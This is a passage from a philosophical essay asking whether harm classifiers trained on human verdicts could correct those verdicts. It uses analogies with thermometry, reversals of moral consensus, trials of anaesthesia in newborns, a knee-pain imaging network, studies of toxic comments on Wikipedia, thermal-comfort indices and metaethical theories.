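Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Some opponents claimed that such marriages were harmful as well as improper. When Virginia defended its ban before the US Supreme Court in 1967, its lawyer argued that interracial families faced much greater pressures than others.

A developer in 1958 who took near-unanimity as the mark of a clear case could have made this mistaken verdict on marriage one of her anchors. She might have done better to ask what the verdict depended on. The verdict that torture is harmful depends on little more than the fact that it hurts, whereas the verdict on marriage rested on claims about biology, religion and what would happen to the children, any of which could be false. Choosing verdicts that depend on few claims is a reasonable way to pick anchors, though it relies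 on people noticing what their verdicts depend on.

Thermometry's fixed points also moved, for example when the Royal Society's committee replaced boiling water with steam. But these changes were at most a few degrees, became smaller over time, and left nearly everything in the same order from cold to hot. The verdict on marriage, by contrast, moved from one end of the scale to the other. The committee could also see the boiling point vary on a thermometer, regardless of what anyone believed about boiling water.

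Moral philosophers usually handle such changes by reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls set out in 1971. People begin with their considered judgments, which they make when they are calm and reasonably well informed and have nothing to gain. They then adjust these judgments and their general principles until the two agree, taking account of arguments and of what they know about the world. Writing only thirteen years after Gallup's first poll, Rawls treated firm convictions, such as opposition to racial discrimination, as "provisional fixed points".

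The method easily accommodates the reversal. Someone in 1958 who believed that the law should treat people equally, and who learned that the supposed biology was false, had good reason to correct the inconsistency by changing her mind about the marriages. But she could instead have kept the verdict and adjusted the principle. Virginia argued that its law did treat the races equally, because it punished the black and the white partner alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection, that someone firmly committed to killing at random might still hold that view in equilibrium. Defenders reply that a scientist with a fixed commitment to creationism would also reach unreasonable results, and that nobody blames the scientific method for that.

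Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, added the restriction that a background theory should support a moral principle on grounds partly independent of the judgments the principle was meant to fit. If a biologist had devised a theory of race to justify keeping the races apart, it would add no support for segregation, however well it fitted that verdict. Likewise, a classifier trained on thousands of books defending a verdict adds no support for it by giving the same verdict.

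Rawls also allowed people to discard judgments in which they have little confidence, and a developer who trains only on clear cases does much the same. The encyclopedia describes the risk for somebody with far-right views who feels some pull towards equality but has little confidence in it. If he discards that judgment at the start, he loses the one that might have changed his mind. A developer who drops every hesitant verdict could likewise lose the first signs that an anchor is wrong.

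The closest parallel with thermometry comes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin's *Iterative Explication*, which builds on Chang's account of how people improve an imperfect standard. As Elgin describes it, investigators set aside cases where people disagreed about warmth and kept the clear ones, which tied the new instrument to the old concept. They checked thermoscopes against the clear cases, then used the thermoscopes to settle some of the unclear ones. They could then use the larger set of settled cases to improve the instrument.

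Elgin thinks that philosophers refine concepts in a similar way. John Locke asked what makes somebody the same person over time. He rejected "the same body" because people grow and lose weight. He also rejected "the same soul" because, if souls can pass from one body to another, Socrates and Cesare Borgia might have shared one. He settled on sameness of consciousness, and realised along the way that he wanted the concept for assigning praise and blame. Clear cases could help refine the concept of harm too. Defining harm as "bodily injury" leaves out the cheated widow, who was harmed but not injured, while "anything unwelcome" wrongly includes a child's vaccination. Elgin allows that a few of the clear cases may turn out to be misclassified.

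Elgin doubts that any device could do for philosophy what the thermoscope did in this process. Using a classifier would also be risky if it settled unclear cases and those cases were then added to the anchors. The thermoscope responded to heat again at each stage, whereas the classifier would be learning from its own earlier guesses. If it had given bodily injury too much weight, it would label the pleading chatbot harmless, and its successor would learn that the chatbot is a clear case of a harmless act.

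Elgin says that every such process needs some criterion for judging whether a revision is an improvement. It should give the same result when reapplied, different people should be able to use it and agree, and its results should be plausible given what they already accept. These requirements rule out useless criteria, but they don't determine the direction of change. Majority approval would have met all three requirements in 1958. Elgin adds that the right criterion depends on the aim of the inquiry and that the whole process can fail.

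The poll figures don't show that anyone in 1958 reasoned their way to a better view, either. Most adults who answered the first poll had died by 2021, and many who replaced them grew up with the opposite verdict. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* (Millgram, 2014) discusses a proposal that starts from how hard it is to change someone's well-developed position using considerations they accept as legitimate. If entrenched views are usually this hard to change, a set of anchors may seldom produce its own correction. A developer who kept her anchors in line with public opinion would have reversed this one between the two polls, and would have reversed it again if opinion had moved back.

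## Can the effects of harm on people serve as an independent check?

Opponents of interracial marriage called it harmful, and a developer could have investigated that claim without a poll, because harm usually has effects. Its victims may bleed, sleep badly, fall ill or avoid the place where it happened. A researcher in 1958 could have compared the health of interracial families with that of other families. She would have needed care, because a family that was doing badly might have been suffering from its neighbours' hostility rather than from the marriage.

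### What a measure of harm should predict

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Psychologists can't check this directly for a concept like intelligence, because nobody can look at a child's intelligence and compare it with the score. In *The Measurement Revolution*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) advise economists who use AI to turn text and images into data. They return to an answer that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave in 1955. A theory of the concept implies what a good measure should correlate with, what it should be distinct from, and how stable it should be in different settings. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of expected relationships a nomological network. No single correlation shows that a test is valid, but each further correlation that fits the theory rules out some of the other things the test might be measuring.

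Cronbach and Meehl's paper describes a case much like the thermometer's. Alfred Binet's intelligence test won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments, and psychologists would have dropped it otherwise. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained of the child's stupidity, psychologists asked what had distorted the teachers' judgments or held the child back, rather than concluding that the test had failed. Whether that was justified depends on what else the scores had predicted by then. School marks would be weak evidence, since teachers give them.

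For a harm classifier, the network might predict that people who receive high-scoring messages are afterwards more distressed, sleep worse or withdraw more than people who receive low-scoring ones. The score should not simply follow swearing or the popularity of the person addressed. It should also predict the same effects on a forum where nobody has tuned the classifier. If these predictions fail, the classifier may be at fault, but so may the theory, as Dell and Rambachan warn. For example, harm of that kind may not make people withdraw.

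Some of these effects are measured with questionnaires, so people still supply the evidence. But a woman who reports that she slept three hours doesn't have to judge whether anyone's message was harmful.

### Surgery on newborns

Well into the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report that 77% of newborns having one common heart operation received only a muscle relaxant, or a relaxant with nitrous oxide. The relaxant paralyses a patient without dulling pain. Nitrous oxide relieves pain, but at normal air pressure it can't produce complete anaesthesia. *Pain in the Neonate* (Tyler, 1988) reports that about half of adults given a relaxant with nitrous oxide could later recall something from the operation.

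Doctors had several reasons for thinking that this did newborns no great harm, which Anand and Hickey (1988), in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, review. Early studies had concluded that a newborn's reactions to pain do not involve the cortex, the outer part of the brain. Some doctors thought that babies who would not remember pain could not interpret it as adults do, or that babies have a high pain threshold to protect them during birth. Others pointed out that many of a newborn's nerves lack a full coat of myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals. (Anand and Hickey reply that adults' pain signals also travel along fibres with little or no myelin.)

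Many anaesthetists also avoided strong anaesthetics for safety, Tyler writes. The drugs can weaken a newborn's heartbeat, and the anaesthetists feared that such frail babies would not tolerate them. *Fetal Pain*, a recent review, holds that many clinicians of the 1980s cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that babies feel nothing. So the verdict that Anand set out to test was partly that the babies suffered little and partly that anaesthetising them would be worse.

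*Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987) reports a test by Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green. Sixteen preterm babies needed an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes after birth. All sixteen received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a powerful opiate. The researchers then measured adrenaline and other stress hormones, blood sugar, and a substance in the urine that indicates how fast the body is breaking down muscle.

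The babies without fentanyl had significantly larger hormonal responses to the surgery, and they were still breaking down more muscle on the second and third days after it. They also had circulatory and metabolic complications and needed more help from a ventilator. The level of adrenaline in a baby's blood doesn't depend on whether the anaesthetist believes that babies feel pain, so the hormone measurements were an independent check. But with only eight babies in each group, the trial could reveal large differences in hormones, not measure how often complications occur. According to the trial's abstract, fentanyl only "may be associated with" a better outcome.

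Other results supported the same conclusion. *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses* (1988) describes a trial on 36 newborns that used halothane, an anaesthetic gas, instead of fentanyl. According to Anand and Hickey, halothane also reduced the stress response. They also describe a randomised study in which 90% of circumcised babies behaved differently for more than 22 hours, compared with 16% of uncircumcised babies. In a similar study, babies who had a local anaesthetic did not show this change. A local anaesthetic mainly blocks signals from nerves near the wound. The cut was the same with or without it, so those signals must have caused most of the disturbance.

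Anand and Hickey admit that none of their data show whether a newborn experiences pain as an older child does. They argue that the stress response matters whatever one thinks about consciousness in newborns. If a baby recovers worse from surgery without fentanyl than with it, doctors have harmed that baby by withholding the drug, even if they never find out what the baby felt.

The trial was not the only thing that changed doctors' minds. Two American anaesthetists had shown in 1981 that preterm babies could safely have fentanyl, and they gave "philosophic objections" to the older practice as their reason for using it. According to Tyler, the American Academy of Pediatrics wrote its 1987 statement on anaesthesia for newborns because of concerns unrelated to Anand's trial. In Britain, some doctors objected in letters to the *Lancet* that half the babies in the trial had received inadequate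 anaesthesia, and the researchers replied that they had used a widely accepted technique. People outside the profession evidently didn't need hormone measurements to reach a verdict. The summary of the *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History* (2019) describes newspapers denouncing "disgraceful doctors" and later printing apologies.

Opinion among specialists did shift. In *Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain* (1988), a survey of British and Irish specialists, most said that even newborns feel pain but were reluctant to prescribe pain relief. The survey appeared a year after the trial, so it can't show what they believed before the trial. *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers* reports that up to 13% of the specialists in that survey denied that newborns feel pain, and that a survey seven years later found none who did. In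 *Neonatal pain* (1993), almost all of the 352 American specialists surveyed accepted that the most premature babies feel pain, and most said they always advocated anaesthesia during surgery.

Treatment changed less than belief, at least outside the operating theatre. *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia*, the plan for a later trial, reports that a baby in intensive care has about ten painful procedures a day and gets specific pain relief for fewer than a quarter of them.

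### Training on pain instead of grades

Effects can also serve as training labels. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses as its case study a 2021 neural network that scores how badly arthritis has damaged a knee. Radiologists usually grade a knee X-ray from 0 to 4, on a scale that doctors developed decades ago with white British patients. In the United States, black patients report much more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade. Researchers had mostly looked for explanations outside the knee, such as stress, but the cause might also have been something inside the knee that the grades didn't measure.

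The network learned to predict from an X-ray alone how much pain a patient reported in a knee. It was trained on about 25,000 X-ray records and tested on 11,320 more from patients it had not seen. On a 100-point scale, black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than those of other patients, nearly all of whom were white. Among patients whose X-rays radiologists had graded the same, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for 9% of it. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43%. Some of the pain that the grades didn't explain therefore came from things visible in the X-rays.

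The researchers considered whether the network had merely learned to recognise a patient's race, but its score also predicted pain among patients of the same race. Among patients who began with equal pain, those with a score one standard deviation worse had about 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. The researchers could not tell which features of the knee the network was using, and it explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. When the network was trained without any black patients, it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for racially mixed training sets of the same size.

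This network was trained mainly to predict pain and secondarily to predict the radiologists' grades, so it is not an example of a classifier that learned human verdicts and then improved on them. Training on the grades alone would have penalized the network whenever its predictions reflected damage that the radiologists had missed. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested more typical classifiers, trained on labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. These classifiers wrongly classified patients as healthy more often if the patients belonged to under-served groups. The study used the same kind of label to determine which patients were really ill, so it could not have shown whether the radiologists had also overlooked illness in those groups.

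### Toxic comments and Wikipedia's editors

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment partly by its likely effect, which is to make someone leave the discussion. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) looked for that effect among Wikipedia's volunteer editors in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*. They collected 57 million comments, in six languages, that editors had left on one another's personal talk pages. They classed a comment as toxic if Perspective gave it at least 0.8 on any of six scales. They then counted the days on which its recipient made any edit in the 100 days before the comment and the 100 days after.

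Editors may become less active after any comment, so Smirnov and colleagues also followed similarly active editors who had received a comment that was not toxic. They calculated

$$\Delta = (\text{after}_{\text{toxic}}-\text{before}_{\text{toxic}})-(\text{after}_{\text{other}}-\text{before}_{\text{other}})$$

In an invented example where the first group falls from 20 active days to 17 and the second from 20 to 18, $\Delta$ is −1. The real figure was −1.2 days for the English Wikipedia, −1.9 for the French and −0.3 for the Italian. The drop was larger after comments with higher scores, as expected if the score tracks something that drives people away. Newcomers were the most vulnerable. Those who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue.

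A preprint of the paper was titled *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, but the weaker wording of the published title is correct. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that a wider quarrel could produce both the toxic comment and the loss of interest. Somebody who vandalises articles, for example, may get an angry message and a ban, and the ban alone would stop the editing. But editors do say that abuse drives them off. In a 2015 survey of 3,845 editors, 5% of those who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing altogether.

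The study is good evidence that Perspective's scores, and the crowd verdicts behind them, pick out comments that on average do some damage. It can't show whether Perspective or the crowd is right when they disagree, because Smirnov and colleagues used only Perspective's scores. It also wouldn't reveal a harm that both miss. Suppose both rate polite condescension as non-toxic, although it drives editors away. Condescending comments would then count as harmless and lower the activity of the comparison group. The measured effect of toxicity would be slightly too small, and nobody would have reason to suspect the error.

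### Testing only the disagreements

To decide between a classifier and its raters, a developer could take only the cases on which they disagree, measure what happened to the people affected, and check whether the classifier's or the raters' verdicts predicted it better. Whoever measures the effects should not know either verdict.

In a hypothetical example of such a check, raters and a classifier judge 20,000 messages that users of a discussion site have sent one another. The developer sets the classifier's threshold so that it flags as many messages as the raters do, because otherwise their disagreements might only reflect that one is stricter than the other. The raters and the classifier agree on 19,200 messages. Of the remaining 800, the classifier alone flags 400 as harmful and the raters alone flag the other 400.

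The site delivers a random half of the disputed messages and holds back the rest, as moderators already do with suspect messages. A month later, a researcher counts how many of the intended recipients in each half have stopped using the site. Without the random split, she couldn't tell a harmful message from one whose recipient was already about to quit.

| Who calls the message harmful (invented data) | Quit after delivery | Quit when the site held it back | Difference |
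|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 52 of 200 (26%) | 22 of 200 (11%) | 15 points |
| Raters only | 24 of 200 (12%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 2 points |

The messages that only the classifier flagged drove away about 15% of the people who received them. For those that only the raters flagged, the figure was 2%, which could easily be chance. The standard error of the gap between these two effects is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.26\times0.74+0.11\times0.89+0.12\times0.88+0.10\times0.90}{200}}\approx0.05$$

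The gap of 13 points is about 2.6 standard errors from zero. This is fairly strong evidence that the classifier was more accurate than the human verdicts on the disputed messages, though the true gap could be from about 3 to 23 points.

A score over all 20,000 messages would have hidden most of this, because two judges who agree on 96% of cases can't differ by more than 4 percentage points in overall accuracy, even if one of them is wrong on all the rest.

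None of the studies above did this with verdicts about harm. The knee researchers came closest by using the network's score and the radiologist's grade together to predict pain. The network's score still helped predict pain, but the grade no longer made a detectable difference.

The test cannot detect harm that the classifier and the raters both miss. To look for such harm, the developer could also measure the effects of a random sample of the messages on which the two agree. Dell and Rambachan explain that the sample must be random because a random sample reveals how a model errs, even when its errors follow no pattern that anyone could have guessed.

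Even if the classifier wins the test, the developer can't yet say that the raters were mistaken. She also needs to explain why they went wrong in these cases, just as what the hand felt earlier explains why it misjudges the temperature of well water. Suppose that most of the disputed messages are mild taunts, and that the recipients had already received dozens like them that week. Raters who see one message at a time would miss the harm. If this explanation is right, raters who see the whole week's messages should change their verdicts. If they don't, the disagreement has some other cause. Perhaps the classifier is flagging messages that announce the closure of a popular group, which make people leave without harming them.

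The newborns' doctors could have given a particularly good explanation of this kind. They judged pain partly by movement and crying, and the muscle relaxant prevented both.

The disputed verdicts also must not decide which effects count. A schoolmaster in 1850 might have agreed to test caning by measuring obedience. If caned pupils became quieter, he would have called it an improvement, while a doctor might have seen a frightened child. Verdicts can also cause the effects used to check them. If moderators ban everyone whose messages the raters flag, the raters will seem good at predicting who leaves the site, because their flags led to the bans.

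People may still interpret the measurements to fit their verdict. According to *The fetal pain paradox*, doctors treat certain reactions as signs of pain in a very premature baby and dismiss the same reactions as reflexes in a fetus of the same age. The developer can reduce this risk by listing beforehand the effects she will count and getting people on both sides of the dispute to agree to the list.

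### Does this correct only the facts?

One could object that none of this corrects a moral verdict. Before 1987, hardly any doctor thought it acceptable to let a baby suffer for no reason. Some thought the baby didn't suffer, and others thought the painkiller might kill it. The trial gave evidence about those factual beliefs and left the moral principle unchanged. More generally, no measurement of adrenaline or sleep shows that stress or sleeplessness is bad. Someone has to make that judgment, and the classifier's owner would be making it when she chose which effects to measure.

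The objection is correct about the newborns, but it matters less than it seems to, because many verdicts about harm depend on facts. A verdict that most people hold on reflection can be mistaken because they have the facts wrong, and showing this corrects a shared error whether or not their principles change. The schoolmasters presumably didn't want their pupils to fall ill or dread learning, so evidence that caning had these effects would have counted against their verdict by their own standards. A classifier that drew attention to this evidence would have been useful, even though the proof would have come from the pupils' health rather than the classifier.

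Some moral realists reject the division between facts and morals that the objection relies on. Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and Peter Railton argued in the 1980s that moral properties are natural properties that people can investigate much as they investigate health. They were partly answering Gilbert Harman, who had contrasted physics with ethics. A physicist who sees a trail in a cloud chamber has to assume there was a particle to explain it. But if you see children set fire to a cat and judge it wrong, your upbringing explains your judgment, and there seems to be no need to assume that the act really was wrong.

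Sturgeon replied that people use moral facts to explain things all the time. He suggested, for example, that widespread opposition to slavery arose when and where it did partly because slavery there was worse than earlier forms. Boyd compared goodness to health, describing it as a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to sustain one another. Harm could be a similar cluster, because injury, fear and isolation often lead to one another.

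Railton described a traveller, Lonnie, who feels wretched and longs for milk because it reminds him of home. He is in fact dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, whereas clear fluids would help. If he happens to drink some and feels better, he may start to want them, although nobody has told him what is good for him. Railton thought that people could learn about their interests from effects in this way, and that societies sometimes do too, when groups whose interests they neglect become discontented. (What is good for Lonnie still depends on what he would want if he knew enough, and the next section takes up accounts of this sort.)

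If these philosophers are right, someone who measures injury, fear and isolation is measuring harm itself, roughly as someone who measures the energy of moving particles is measuring temperature. An opponent will say that fear already explains the sleepless nights, and that calling the messages "harmful" adds nothing. A naturalist can answer that the motion of particles also explains why mercury expands, yet nobody concludes that temperature explains nothing. But physicists justified identifying temperature with a property of particles by deriving exact laws from that identification. Nobody has done anything comparable for harm, so identifying it with these effects remains a philosophical proposal. The disagreement test can't confirm the proposal, because people who reject it would expect the same results.

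In practice, people can use the test without accepting Boyd's theory. They only have to agree that the listed effects are bad for whoever suffers them, whether they consider this a fact or a shared attitude.

### Harms that leave no trace, and harms that are justified

Even if people agree on the list, the test handles two kinds of case badly. One is harm that somebody has good reason to cause. A doctor who tells a patient that she has cancer may cause her months of poor sleep. An experienced Wikipedia editor who tells a newcomer that his article is plagiarised may cause him to stop editing. Both messages would count as harmful in the invented trial. That may be accurate, but a site would be wrong to remove them.

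A good comparison can deal with part of this problem. Anand and his colleagues compared two ways of doing the same operation, so the difference between the groups was stress that the babies didn't need to bear. Comparing babies who had surgery with babies who didn't would instead have shown that surgery is very stressful. The developer could likewise compare a blunt rejection with a kinder one that gives the same news. But a schoolmaster who believes that a lazy boy deserves to suffer would regard the suffering as the purpose of the caning, and no comparison of effects can show whether the boy deserves it.

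The other kind is harm without measurable effects. Which effects can be measured depends on the instruments, and the range tends to grow. The Medical Research Foundation's *Transforming pain management in babies* describes brain imaging that found strong responses in the cortex of babies who showed no outward signs such as crying. Doctors who watched only for crying would have recorded no effect. Brain imaging needs interpreting too. Scientific American's *The Mystery of How Babies Experience Pain* cautions that it shows the sensory side of pain and not what the baby feels.

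Better instruments won't detect every case. Suppose a landlord films a tenant in her bedroom for years, shows the films to nobody, and dies without her finding out. She sleeps well and likes the flat. Most people would say that he harmed her, or at least wronged her, but no study of her health would show it. If raters flagged cases like this one and a classifier didn't, the measured effects would match the classifier's verdict, and the developer would conclude that the raters had imagined a harm.

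## Is harm like temperature or like feeling comfortable?

The tenant whose landlord secretly filmed her slept well and liked her flat, so no measurement of her health could settle whether he harmed her. Similarly, thermometers replaced human judgment of how hot the air in a room is, but not of whether the people in it are comfortable, which engineers still determine by asking them. Someone who says that well water is warmer in winter can be wrong, but someone who says she feels chilly in an office at 22°C is almost always right, even if everyone else there is content.

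If harm is like temperature, a good enough classifier could show that nearly everyone has misjudged an act. If it is like comfort, the people affected are the final authority on whether the act harmed them, and a classifier can only predict what they will say.

### An index fitted to votes

Engineers have a kind of instrument for comfort, and they made it much as developers make a harm classifier, by fitting it to human verdicts. The predicted mean vote, an index the Danish engineer Ole Fanger published in 1970, estimates the average answer of a large group of people who rate how they feel on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). The current international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), lists its inputs as people's activity and clothing, the air's temperature, speed and humidity, and the heat radiating from surrounding surfaces.

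The calculation starts with a heat balance. Let $M$ be the heat that a person's body produces, and let $L$ be how much of it would be left over if her skin and sweating were at comfortable levels, both in watts per square metre of skin. A formula then turns the surplus into a vote:

$$\text{predicted vote} = (0.303\,e^{-0.036M}+0.028)\,L$$

A surplus of 10 watts gives a vote of +0.5 for someone at a desk, where $M$ is about 70, and +0.3 for someone walking about, where $M$ is about 116. An engineer can check the heat balance with physical instruments, but the constants in the formula come from votes. According to *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019), Fanger relied on climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 people, most of them college-aged.

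Cheung and colleagues compared the index with 56,771 votes from real buildings around the world. It matched the individual's vote 34% of the time and was off by about one point on average. Nearly 41% of the votes were "neutral", so a rule that always predicted "neutral" would have matched more often. Fanger meant the index to predict averages, so individual votes are a harsh test, but it did badly on averages too. For each extra point on the index, the average vote rose by only 0.41 points. This may be partly because researchers in real buildings have to estimate what people are wearing and how active they are. People there also open windows, take off jumpers and get used to their climate.

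### Why the votes win

ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, defines comfort as "that condition of mind that expresses satisfaction with the thermal environment". Under the standard that ASHRAE (2022) approved, occupants' survey answers directly determine whether they are satisfied. An engineer who has no survey, perhaps because nobody has moved in yet, uses the index to predict those answers. If the index predicts "neutral" and half the office is shivering, the index is wrong by definition.

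The engineer can still look for errors, such as a misread question or too few replies. But however many people in a room are comfortable, their answers can't show that a shivering colleague is comfortable too. ASHRAE calls a room satisfactory when more than 80% of its occupants are satisfied, and it doesn't treat the rest as mistaken, whereas a dataset builder who keeps only the majority's label treats the outvoted raters as mistaken.

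People can be wrong about facts closely related to their comfort. A clerk may blame the air for her chill when a cold window is drawing heat from her body. She can use a thermometer to find out that she is wrong about the cause, even though she does feel cold. People with severe hypothermia sometimes feel hot and take off their clothes. They do feel hot, but anyone who concludes from this that he is out of danger is badly mistaken, and a thermometer could show it.

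Knowing more about a person has not yet replaced asking her whether she is comfortable. An earlier study reported that engineers could predict someone's preferences from those of people with similar personalities or similar past answers. Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, tested this again on the earlier study's 20 participants in Singapore and on 72 new ones, who were asked on their watches seven times a day whether they would rather be cooler or warmer. By the original study's measure, always predicting the most common answer worked as well as predicting from similar people. Few people had wanted a change, so there was little data on the cases that mattered most. Tartarini and Schiavon (2025) recommend that engineers ask people which way they would like the temperature to change. ASHRAE (2026) has added a suggested survey question on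 whether people usually feel colder or hotter than others, partly to help decide where they should sit.

### Measuring a good life and a good person

Comfort matters less than harm, but the same problem arises with quality of life, which medical researchers measure with questionnaires. In *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, Cupples compares their work with the history of the thermometer. People eventually settled on one standard meaning for temperature. Following the philosopher Leah McClimans, Cupples argues that this can't happen with quality of life, because there are always new questions to ask about what it means in a particular setting. Patients also have to interpret the questionnaire. A violinist and a night watchman who each lose a finger might both tick "some difficulty with daily tasks" and have very different losses in mind.

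Questionnaires on the effects of cataracts illustrate the problem. In 2009, Black, Browne and colleagues found that 30 to 50% of a group of British patients scored so well before surgery that they had little or no room to improve. Yet about 93% said afterwards that their problem was better. The researchers concluded that doctors needed a better questionnaire, rather than that the patients had imagined the benefit. They treated these reports of improvement much as engineers treat votes on comfort.

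Cupples and McClimans may be too quick to say that the meaning can never settle, since "degree of cold" must have looked as hopeless to Boyle in the 1660s. But quality-of-life researchers have nothing comparable to the different kinds of thermometer that later agreed. A measure can also correct some answers without a settled meaning. If a patient reports walking a mile every day and his nurse knows he hasn't left his bed, the dispute doesn't depend on what a good life is.

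The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Jessie Sun have considered an even more ambitious "moralometer", which would measure how good a person is overall. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Conceptual and Methodological Challenges of Developing a Moralometer*, summarises their conclusion that an accurate one is probably infeasible. Its designer could ask people about themselves or one another, observe behaviour, or take physiological readings. If the criteria are flexible, each judge decides what counts as goodness and how much weight to give it, so two judges' scores may not measure the same thing. Researchers could fix the criteria themselves, but then anyone who rejects their weights can reject the score.

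Developers of harm classifiers face the same choice when they pick between crowd labels and a written policy. Their task is easier in one respect, because they score single acts rather than whole characters. Schwitzgebel and Sun allow that a narrower measure, such as one of honesty, might support some conclusions, and that a general score might too if its contentious assumptions are stated openly.

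### What did the schoolmasters get wrong?

Suppose caning harmed slow pupils, although nearly every schoolmaster in 1850 denied it even after thinking it over. Philosophers disagree about what kind of mistake the schoolmasters made, and so about what anyone could correct.

Naturalist realists such as Richard Boyd think the schoolmasters got a fact wrong, as people did about the wells. Boyd's best argument is about how words get their meaning. People used the word "water" for H₂O long before any chemist knew what water was, because H₂O was what they were responding to. "Harm" could likewise refer to whatever condition has shaped people's use of the word over time, even if most of them describe that condition badly. Anyone who tracked it more closely could then correct everyone else.

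Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied with a thought experiment about a planet where people use the word "wrong" as we do, to condemn and forbid, but where a different property has shaped their use of it. If they say that caning isn't wrong and we say that it is, we seem to disagree. But Boyd's account implies that we don't, because their word and ours refer to different properties. The objection is weaker for "harm". If their word "harm" turned out to track loss of honour, we might well decide that they had a different concept.

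Other philosophers tie value to how people would respond under ideal conditions. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is wrong if an observer who knew all the non-moral facts, imagined them vividly and had no stake in the matter would disapprove of it. Peter Railton gives a similar account of a person's own good, in which what is good for Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller, is what a fully informed Lonnie would want for himself in that position. This view is attractive because it allows people to be wrong about what is good for them while still tying their good to their own responses. It would be strange to call something good for a person who would be indifferent to it however well he understood it.

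This account also explains why the landlord seems to have harmed the filmed tenant, since she would surely object if she knew. A researcher could find evidence that she would object by talking to people who discovered they had been filmed in this way. To correct the schoolmasters, someone would have to show that they would change their verdict if they knew what caning did and could imagine being caned. A classifier that predicted informed verdicts could help show this.

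It is hard to say which conditions are ideal. If they include "sees harm accurately", the account is circular. If they include only full and vivid information, they can distort a response. A diner who vividly pictured everyone's digestion might lose her appetite even though nothing was wrong with the food. Ideal judges might also disagree. Michael Smith argues that fully rational people would converge, while David Lewis, who held a similar theory, left open that they might not.

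Relativists expect some disagreement to remain. Gilbert Harman compared right and wrong to motion. A passenger's cup is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and neither description is the true one. He argued that moralities arise from tacit bargaining, and offered as evidence the common view that harming people is much worse than failing to help them. Rich and poor both gain from a rule against harming, but a strong duty to help would mainly burden the rich, so a compromise between them would produce this difference. On Harman's view, a classifier could show the schoolmasters that they had broken their own code, but it could show that the code was mistaken only by the standards of some other code.

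In a post, Schwitzgebel outlined a way to test whether moral views merely drift. The test would score many societies over centuries on 26 values, such as racial equality, from −1 to +1. If the scores wander at random, no position should be hard to leave. If societies slowly approach the moral truth, those near it should tend to stay and those far away should tend to move towards it. The worldwide decline in support for slavery fits the second pattern. But societies conquer, trade with and copy one another, so they are not independent instruments. A reader of the post also pointed out that capitalism could push them all in one direction without making them better.

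Expressivists, among them A. J. Ayer, Charles Stevenson, Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, deny that moral judgments mainly describe anything. In their view, someone who calls caning wrong is expressing opposition to it. This would explain why people who sincerely call it wrong usually try to stop it, and why no list of facts about caning seems to amount to the judgment that it is wrong. Stevenson separated disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Evidence can resolve a disagreement in belief, and the disagreement in attitude often ends as a result, but it doesn't have to.

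An expressivist can still say "I might be wrong". For Blackburn, this means roughly that I might change my attitude if I improved by my own current standards, for example by knowing more or being less partial. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this oddly lets me accept that other people have mistaken attitudes that no such improvement would remove, but apparently not that I do. Blackburn disputes this. Expressivism also suits "wrong" better than "harm", because a schoolmaster can calmly agree that caning harms a boy and still recommend it.

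All four views allow someone to correct schoolmasters who don't know what caning does to pupils. They differ over a schoolmaster who knows all the effects, has no stake in the matter, reasons consistently and still says that caning does no harm. Boyd could say that this man is wrong about a fact. Firth or Railton could say so only if he still fell short of the ideal conditions, and Harman could say so only by the standards of another code. Blackburn would be opposing the man's attitude. No classifier could give him evidence that he would have to accept.

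### Cases on which people stay divided

Regnault could reject mercury thermometers because he assumed that a bath has only one temperature. Anyone who wants to correct verdicts about harm would like to assume that each act does one definite amount of harm, but moral dilemmas cast doubt on this. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother, who lived only for him, and leaving to fight the Germans. Bernard Williams argued that in such conflicts a person who acts for the best can still reasonably regret what he didn't do. A physicist who rejects one of two conflicting readings has no similar reason for regret.

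Joseph Raz proposed a test for whether two things lie on one scale. Suppose a swindler takes £5,000 from one person, a lie permanently estranges another from her brother, and neither harm seems worse. If the harms were exactly equal, taking another £50 would make the fraud worse than the lie. Most people would say it doesn't. With temperature, by contrast, if neither of two baths is hotter, warming one by a hundredth of a degree makes it the hotter one.

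But somebody testing the baths by hand would also say that neither was hotter, because they wouldn't notice a hundredth of a degree. So the verdicts about the £50 might mean that the two harms can't be ranked precisely, or only that people are poor at detecting small differences. We can't tell which, because we have no equivalent for harm of the thermometer we could use on the baths.

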